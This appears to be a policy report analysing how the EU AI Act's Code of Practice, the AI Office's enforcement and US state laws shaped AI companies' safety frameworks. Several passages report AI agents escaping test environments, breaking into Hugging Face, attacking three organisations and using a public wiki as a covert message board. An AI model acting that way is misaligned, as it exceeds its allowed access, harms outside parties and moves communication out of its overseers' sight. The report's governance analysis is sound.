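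Incident reporting is a clearer addition. OpenAI now has a response plan under which staff triage incidents, look for the root cause and check whether the law requires a report. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which shows why such a plan matters. In version 3.1, Google added learning from incidents and reporting them to its description of monitoring.

The Code therefore probably took more staff time at the leading labs than at Microsoft or Amazon. Staff time is a poor measure of how much a lab changed its practices, though. A lab that already ran a weapons test and now also sends five sample answers from it to Brussels has more work, but its model is no safer. The regulator does learn more, which could matter later.

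### Promises the Code keeps in place

A comparison of texts can also miss an effect because nothing happened. The effect of the Code on a lab is

effect = practice with the Code − practice without it

whereas outsiders can observe only how practice changed over time. Suppose a lab would score 34 before and after signing, but would have slipped to 28 without the Code. The documents would show no change even though the Code was worth six points.

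*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the campaign group The Midas Project, argues that companies which write their own rules and judge their own performance will weaken those rules as the commercial stakes rise. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and said the old policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". That pressure remains under the Code because signatories still judge whether their own models have reached a risk tier. But they must send their evidence to a regulator, which makes it riskier to understate what a model can do.

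In December 2025, Anthropic argued for binding rules, writing that California's law ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it publicly abandoned its pause commitment. Neither that law nor the Code prevented this, because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which says that legal requirements that exceed or differ from it go into separate documents.

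Where the voluntary policy no longer covers something that the law still requires, the difference roughly indicates which commitments the law is keeping in place. The table compares what Williams and Freund found missing or weaker in version 3.0 with the Code's requirements.

| Missing or weaker in Anthropic's version 3.0 | What the Code still requires |
|---|---|
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Assess both |
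| Cyber operations, previously under assessment but never a formal category | Assess cyber offence |
| Implied promise to pause if risks are unacceptable | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria |
| Safeguards specified for two levels beyond current models | Describe safeguards for every tier, including at least one not yet reached |
| Security against theft by states at higher capability levels | Protect against insiders and non-state attackers |

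The first two rows are the best evidence that rules prevent backsliding. Anthropic no longer prioritizes nuclear weapons or cyberattacks in its voluntary policy, perhaps because it thinks they are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but its compliance framework covers both. California's law also names these risks, so the Code is only partly responsible for their inclusion. OpenAI's decision to address the risk of manipulation again is a smaller example, but it is almost entirely due to the Code.

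On the pause, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic could now publish a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justifies release. That would be difficult to defend for a model under the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the relevant measure as basing decisions about development, release and use on whether the company deems the systemic risks acceptable. If Anthropic deemed them unacceptable, it would have to withhold the model or reduce the risk, whatever its voluntary policy allows. It could also choose more lenient criteria beforehand, for instance by counting only the risk it adds to what competitors already cause.

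The Code does not protect the commitment in the last row, which is Anthropic's commitment to defend future models against state-backed attackers. The Code's minimum does not include those attackers, so Anthropic could drop the commitment and still meet the minimum.

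## What the AI Office asked of signatories in private

The AI Office sees more than the public does, because signatories with systemic-risk models send it their full frameworks and Model Reports. From August 2025 it could press companies to improve but could not compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order safeguards, and companies can face fines. Little is public about its supervision in either period, and most of what is public concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

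### A year of dialogue

In the first phase, the AI Office held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers sent information, and the AI Office worked with them on how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the approach "very cooperative".

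The Commission has not published a list of the companies that took part or of any changes they made, which makes the Code much harder to judge. If an official told Amazon that its framework needed a section on manipulation, and Amazon added one only to the version it sends to the Commission, outsiders would not know. Such advice would probably help Amazon more than Anthropic, which has more staff who already know what a good framework contains.

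Some signs suggest that dialogue alone had limited effect. Amazon updated a training-data summary six days before the Commission could impose fines, and a summary from Cohere is dated two days before. In August the Commission also had to send formal questions to companies that had ignored its informal questions about copyright. But these signs concern data and copyright, while the dialogues were mainly about systemic risk and may have worked better there.

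### The powers since August 2026

The Commission wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. The AI Office would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of steps, backed by fines.

| Step | What the AI Office or the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
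|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91 of the AI Act) | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test a model, directly or through outside experts, with access to the model and its source code | None |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Order compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

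Before testing a model or ordering measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This could be useful in dealing with a firm that has no framework. Mistral promised governments in Seoul that it would publish one, and nothing happened when the deadline passed. If a firm made a binding commitment to the Commission to write one by a certain date, breaking it could lead to a fine.

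Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million for false, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model, not the 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph gives for withholding information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists these among the offences Article 101 covers.

The fixed amount of €15 million matters for smaller developers because it is higher than 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A firm with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion, but that would still be 3% of its turnover. These are maximums, and the Commission would have to take the seriousness of the breach into account.

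### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Some accounts date the requests to 29 August, three days after that report.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but can be fined for not answering only after a second, formal demand. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, where a new request follows if the first goes unanswered, and a fine is possible after that.

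There were two sets of questions. The first was about safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

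The second set, about copyright, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55. Mätzler also concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects every provider to have checked whether its models pose systemic risk. For a firm near the threshold, the answer about that check may matter more than any other. Mistral can label Large 3 an ordinary general-purpose model on its website without showing a calculation. If the AI Office asks for the calculation, Mistral could be fined for supplying a false number.

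Several of the less prepared firms would have found the safety questions awkward. In its public framework, Microsoft promises strong protection against theft only for models rated high or critical. Amazon used no outside evaluator for its hacking tests. Mistral cannot monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

### Who received them

Virkkunen at first named no recipients of the binding requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had since named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese firms also received binding requests. None of the coverage names Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral or IBM as a recipient.

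Virkkunen said some developers received no safety questions in August because the Commission had been in "very close" dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, drawing on a report by Agence Europe, likewise writes that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal exchange. So if Microsoft received no request, it may already have been talking to the AI Office, while a request to Mistral, if there was one, might mean it had stayed out of those talks.

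IBM best fits the description of a company that received a request, but only for the copyright questions. AIAL found no training-data summaries for IBM's recent Granite models, and a missing summary was one of the two reasons Virkkunen gave for contacting a company. The AI Office would not learn from such a request how IBM handles severe risks.

Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while Inside IT gave that figure for all the requests combined. In September, 21 companies had signed the full Code and xAI had signed one chapter, so on either count at least nine recipients had not signed any part of it. This is consistent with the Commission's promise to ask signatories for less.

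### Closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic

The known follow-up concerns two leading labs. In July, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Code sets deadlines for such reports, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when this one had arrived, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the problem for weeks.

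In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the July incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the clearest public sign that the AI Office reads what companies send and sometimes finds it lacking. It also shows that these two labs were questioned despite having mature safety policies.

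Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about changed practices directly pressures the companies, because reporting no changes would look bad. But any changes they report would be due at least as much to the incidents as to the Code.

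By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both July incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a test.

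The answer will also affect less prepared firms. If the Commission's broad reading prevails, Amazon's rule, which covers only deployment, would be hard to defend for a systemic-risk model. If that reading is rejected, Amazon has less reason to extend its rules to internal use.

### Why inexperienced firms could benefit most

A company that has never written a safety framework has to work out what terms like "systemic risk acceptance criteria" mean in practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have spent years on such questions. Advice from the AI Office could save a newcomer much of that work, because its officials, unlike any company, can compare confidential frameworks from the whole industry. They cannot pass on a competitor's secrets, but they can tell a company that its plan is unusually thin.

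The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is the most detailed help on governance so far. The commitment asks companies to divide up responsibility for risk, give the responsible people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on the division of responsibility, which it finds most in need of clarification. Besides the legal reading and the checklist, it compares this measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and sets priorities for implementing it. It also explains that "resources" include staff, money, computing power and access to information.

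Amazon could benefit from such a checklist, since its public framework mentions neither the board nor an internal audit. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored poorly on internal audit, so the report is relevant to more experienced companies too. The report also came late. If the safety chapter applies to Mistral Large 4, Mistral had to approve its framework by 22 September, five weeks before the Commission published the report. Amazon had just under five weeks to use the report before it released Ergo.

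A formal request can help an inexperienced firm in a less welcome way, by exposing gaps in what its staff know. A company that has to explain how it protects its models from theft must find somebody who knows, and its managers will find out if nobody does. The law firm WSGR advises providers to decide in advance who will answer requests, who will check the answers for accuracy and when to involve senior staff.

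Staff at AI providers can also alert the AI Office directly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for these whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Such reports could matter most at firms that publish little. An employee at Mistral, for example, would know whether the company has a finished framework, which outsiders have been unable to determine.

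### A unit of 36 people

The AI Office may have little time for such firms. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, about one for each company that received a request in August. If the unit dealt only with severe risks, it would have between two and seven staff for each provider, since the safety chapter's drafters expected it to bind 5 to 15 providers. But those staff would have to read long technical arguments about weapons and loss of control, check them against test results, and start again whenever a company releases a stronger model.

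The leading labs release such models often and had the most alarming incidents in 2026, so a small team would sensibly start with them. Virkkunen told a group of news agencies that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic had just caused real damage. By the same logic, Mistral Large 4 deserves attention because of its hacking capabilities and open weights. IBM and Aleph Alpha would rightly come near the end of the list.

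The AI Office can draw on outside help. It has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks, and in 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Both models again come from leading labs. The AI Office is still working out some of its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, presumably tests by evaluators who work inside the company.

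### Criticism and the Commission's reply

Christoph considers the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and worries that too much informal engagement would damage its credibility. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. The Digital Omnibus adds to the workload by making the AI Office responsible for many AI products as well as the models behind them.

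The complaint about resources is stronger than the complaint about speed. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect. Its early cases led to no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take the rules more seriously. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. If it opens investigations in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, which is not slow by that standard.

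But the duties began a year earlier, and even then the AI Office excused some developers from the safety questions. Christoph had suggested asking every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, which would have revealed weak spots before companies got used to them. Excusing some developers saved effort and may have been reasonable if the earlier dialogues were thorough, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

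In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups ask the Commission to follow up its requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their call to verify companies' computation figures is crucial for the less prepared firms. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have all released models whose estimated training computation is close to the legal threshold, so a small error in a company's own figure could decide whether the safety chapter applies.

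The Commission denies that it is only making threats. In September Regnier said that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Virkkunen had written on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

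These replies address the Commission's legal powers and its willingness to use them, not the criticism about staff. Opening two investigations of large American companies would show resolve, but would also occupy many of the people who might otherwise read a first framework from Mistral or Amazon.

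## Separating the Code's effect from other laws and promises

A company that improved its safety policy after July 2025 may have done so for reasons other than the Code. Nearly all the companies discussed so far had also made the Seoul commitments, and by the end of 2025 California and New York had adopted laws on the same subject. Microsoft is the best case for separating these causes, because it published versions of its framework before and after the Code and named three sets of rules as reasons for its edits. Comparing the texts suggests that the Code mainly changed which dangers Microsoft promises to look for, and the state laws mainly changed what it promises to publish.

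### A promise and three sets of rules

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list 16 companies, including Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Meta and the three leading labs. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to tell the public when they changed their approach and why. But the commitments do not specify which severe risks a framework must cover, and they set no penalty for breaking them.

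California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach". The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks and then to do what they have written, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Legislators had already removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

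New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires frameworks to cover nearly the same topics. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two main differences. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and gives its regulator broad power to write further rules.

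| | Seoul commitments | AI Act and the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Promise of May 2024, due February 2025 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute limit | None | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue limit for the framework duty | None | None | $500 million | $500 million |
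| Public framework | Yes | A summary, only where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not specified | Yes, in the Code | No | No |

The last row is the most useful clue. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion might qualify, because the definition includes theft by false pretence. Swaying an election would not qualify unless the same incident also caused harm on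 that scale and fitted one of the three descriptions.

### Which policies came first

The Seoul deadline explains why most of the frameworks exist. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported in November that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. METR had already compared 12 frameworks in March, so the increase came around the Paris summit, before the Code was published in the middle of the year.

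Microsoft says in both versions of its framework that it stems from the Seoul commitments, and Amazon wrote its own to meet them. Cohere also published a framework in February 2025. None of the three wrote its first framework because of the Code. Mistral AI and IBM made the same commitments but have not published a framework, even since the Code appeared.

The Commission appointed the drafters of the Code's safety chapter about nine months before publication, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, so companies preparing for Paris could read early drafts. Those drafts may have influenced some of what the companies wrote in their frameworks. But the companies had made their promise several months before the drafters started, so the Code cannot explain why they decided to write frameworks.

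Timing also makes California's SB 53 an unlikely cause of one of the later revisions. Google DeepMind published its framework with a new section on manipulation on 22 September 2025. The EU's duties had applied for seven weeks by then, while SB 53 had been before an Assembly committee only 11 days earlier. Microsoft's revision of February 2026 and OpenAI's new document of May 2026 came after both the Code and the start of California's law, so their dates fit either explanation.

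New York's RAISE Act is the weakest candidate explanation in Microsoft's case. Microsoft's change log treats the Act as final in February 2026, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's first signature to December 2025 and the signature on the amended text to 27 March 2026. Microsoft may have worked from the amendment that legislators introduced on 6 January. Which text it used hardly matters, because the amendment brought New York's law into line with California's.

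### Whose words Microsoft used

Shared wording is better evidence of the Code's effect than timing, because it suggests which document the company used. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", and Microsoft now tracks a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". The two phrases are too close to be a coincidence, and neither state law contains anything similar.

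The Code's effect is less clear for loss of control. Microsoft defines this risk with the Code's three verbs, as Google DeepMind did, so the definition probably comes from the Code. But the state laws also cover models that evade control, so Microsoft might have added the risk because of those laws and used the Code's definition because it was more precise.

Two other edits come from EU law but not from the Code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, interpret the AI Act itself. Microsoft's one-third rule for fine-tuned models matches the one in the guidelines. When a base model's training compute is unknown, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields explains, and Microsoft does the same.

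In the other edit, Microsoft lowered the compute threshold at which it screens a model, from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 10^25. Both state laws use 10^26, so they didn't require the change, and only the AI Act explains it.

State law also influenced Microsoft's framework. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, and Microsoft now promises to publish "all material revisions" within 30 days. The Code often requires no publication. Microsoft also added a passage about aligning its framework with "international, national, or industry consensus" standards, which closely follows the first topic California requires frameworks to cover. Microsoft's phrase "serious or critical incidents" seems to combine terms from different laws. "Serious incident" is the EU's term, which Microsoft already used in 2025, and "critical safety incident" is the term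 in California and New York.

| Microsoft's edit | Closest match | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | The Code's definition | The Code |
| Loss of control | The Code's definition; the state laws also cover the subject | The Code for the wording, any of the three for the subject |
| Risk modelling for each tracked risk | A separate measure in the Code | The Code |
| Open-ended red teaming and wider search for new risks | The Code's open-ended testing and list of research methods | Probably the Code |
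| Screening from 10^25 FLOP | The AI Act's threshold | AI Act |
| One-third rule for fine-tuning | The Commission's guidelines | AI Act |
| Review at least every twelve months | The Code and both state laws | Unclear |
| Revisions public within 30 days | Both state laws | State laws |
| Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved | The public reports on new models that both state laws require | State laws |
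| Passage on national, international and industry standards | Both state laws | State laws |
| Deeper assessment repeated after material changes | Similar triggers in the Code; Microsoft cites industry standards | Unclear |

The edits most likely to come from the Code are also among the most useful for safety. Modeling how an attacker might use its system can help a company design better tests, whereas a 30-day publication rule mostly helps outsiders follow what the company is doing. But the Code's contribution is less complete, since Microsoft has set no thresholds for manipulation or loss of control.

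State law may also explain why Microsoft weakened some of its promises. California and New York both require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company's lawyers would then have good reason to delete any promise it might not keep. Microsoft's decision to stop repeating its deeper assessments every six months is consistent with this explanation, as is its removal of the line on monitoring models' written reasoning. No document confirms this explanation, and Microsoft gives a different reason for changing the assessments.

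Harmful manipulation is a convenient marker of the Code's effect at other companies too. Of the six signatories discussed here that have a public framework, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added manipulation after July 2025, while Amazon, Cohere and Anthropic have not publicly done so. By this measure, the Code visibly affected two of the three leading labs (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and one of the three less prepared firms (Microsoft). Cohere should perhaps not count, because the safety chapter may not bind it.

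A deeper weakness of wording as evidence is that all these texts draw on common sources. The drafters of the Code chose the four specified risks "taking into account international approaches". New York's legislators wrote that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build on those frameworks. Companies that made the Seoul commitments agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, and the Code includes a similar provision about release decisions. A match between a company's policy and a law may therefore mean that lawmakers copied industry practice.

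The Code could also have influenced a company through California's SB 53, which requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company might well treat the Code as one of these, which would make the Code's effect harder to separate from SB 53's. The manipulation wording is specific enough to largely avoid this problem, but the yearly review is not, because almost any regulator might have asked for one.

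### Between 10^25 and 10^26

A developer whose largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train must meet the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. It has no such duties under California or New York law. If such a developer adopts a new safety practice, the state laws are less likely to be the cause.

Several of the less prepared signatories probably fall in this range or just below it. The most likely are Mistral AI (with Large 2 and perhaps Large 4), Amazon (with Ergo) and Microsoft (with the newly trained MAI-Base-2). The estimates for these models are all close to the EU's threshold and far from California's. Ergo, for example, would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, nine times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. Cohere's Command A could be near the EU's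 threshold. IBM and Aleph Alpha are below both thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document to meet California's law, which suggests they consider themselves above its threshold.

The EU's rules matter more for the less prepared firms than for the leading labs. If the Code disappeared, OpenAI would still have to publish a framework under California law, while Mistral would have only the AI Act's general duties and its own overdue Seoul promise.

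If SB 53 applied to Amazon, the company's framework would have to describe how it handles risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The February 2025 framework does not describe this, and Amazon does not seem to have revised it. The simplest explanation is that Amazon has not trained a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though it might also be interpreting the law in its own favor.

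Unfortunately, this range is also where outsiders can see the least of how companies comply. California requires companies to publish their frameworks and the Code mostly does not, so companies covered only by EU law are the most likely to comply in private.

Another problem with reasoning from coverage is that a law can change a company's policy before any of its published models crosses the threshold. Microsoft adopted several of California's rules, although no model it is known to have trained comes near 10^26 FLOP. It may have started training a larger model, which would be enough to bring it under the law, or its lawyers may have preferred one policy that would satisfy every jurisdiction.

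### Meta as a comparison

Meta made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the Code. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has since replaced that framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds a section on loss of control and introduces public reports on individual models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives results for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but does not list harmful manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

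Meta therefore changed in some of the same ways as Microsoft without having signed. It added loss of control, a risk that appears in both the Code and the state laws, but not manipulation, which appears only in the Code. Its new reports also resemble the summaries of risk assessments that California requires developers to publish when a new model comes out. This fits the idea that the Code caused Microsoft to add manipulation, and that Microsoft would probably have added loss of control anyway.

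A comparison with only one non-signatory is weak evidence, and a second non-signatory, NVIDIA, weakens it further. METR lists persuasion and manipulation among the risks in NVIDIA's framework. NVIDIA had published a framework by March 2025, so it probably included manipulation independently of the Code. OpenAI also treated manipulation as a risk category until it dropped the category in April 2025. Microsoft could in principle have taken the idea from a competitor, though its wording suggests that it came from the Code.

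Meta still has to show the Commission how it meets the AI Act, and it may have studied the Code closely for that purpose. Comparing Meta with Microsoft can therefore show at most what signing added, which is probably less than the Code's whole effect. A company that faced neither the AI Act nor the state laws would be a better comparison, but no major American developer is in that position.

### Evidence that could come in 2027

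A legal challenge to the state laws may soon help separate their effect from the Code's better than any comparison of wording. DWT expects the laws could be prime targets of a federal challenge, because an executive order by President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If a court struck them down, Microsoft could drop its 30-day publication rule but would still have to assess manipulation for any systemic-risk model it sells in the EU. The next revision of its framework would then show fairly clearly which promises depended on which law.

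If the laws survive, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents offers a smaller test of whether a company is following the Code or state law. The Code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and California allows 15 days. A company that adopts a general 72-hour rule around January 2027 almost certainly took it from New York.
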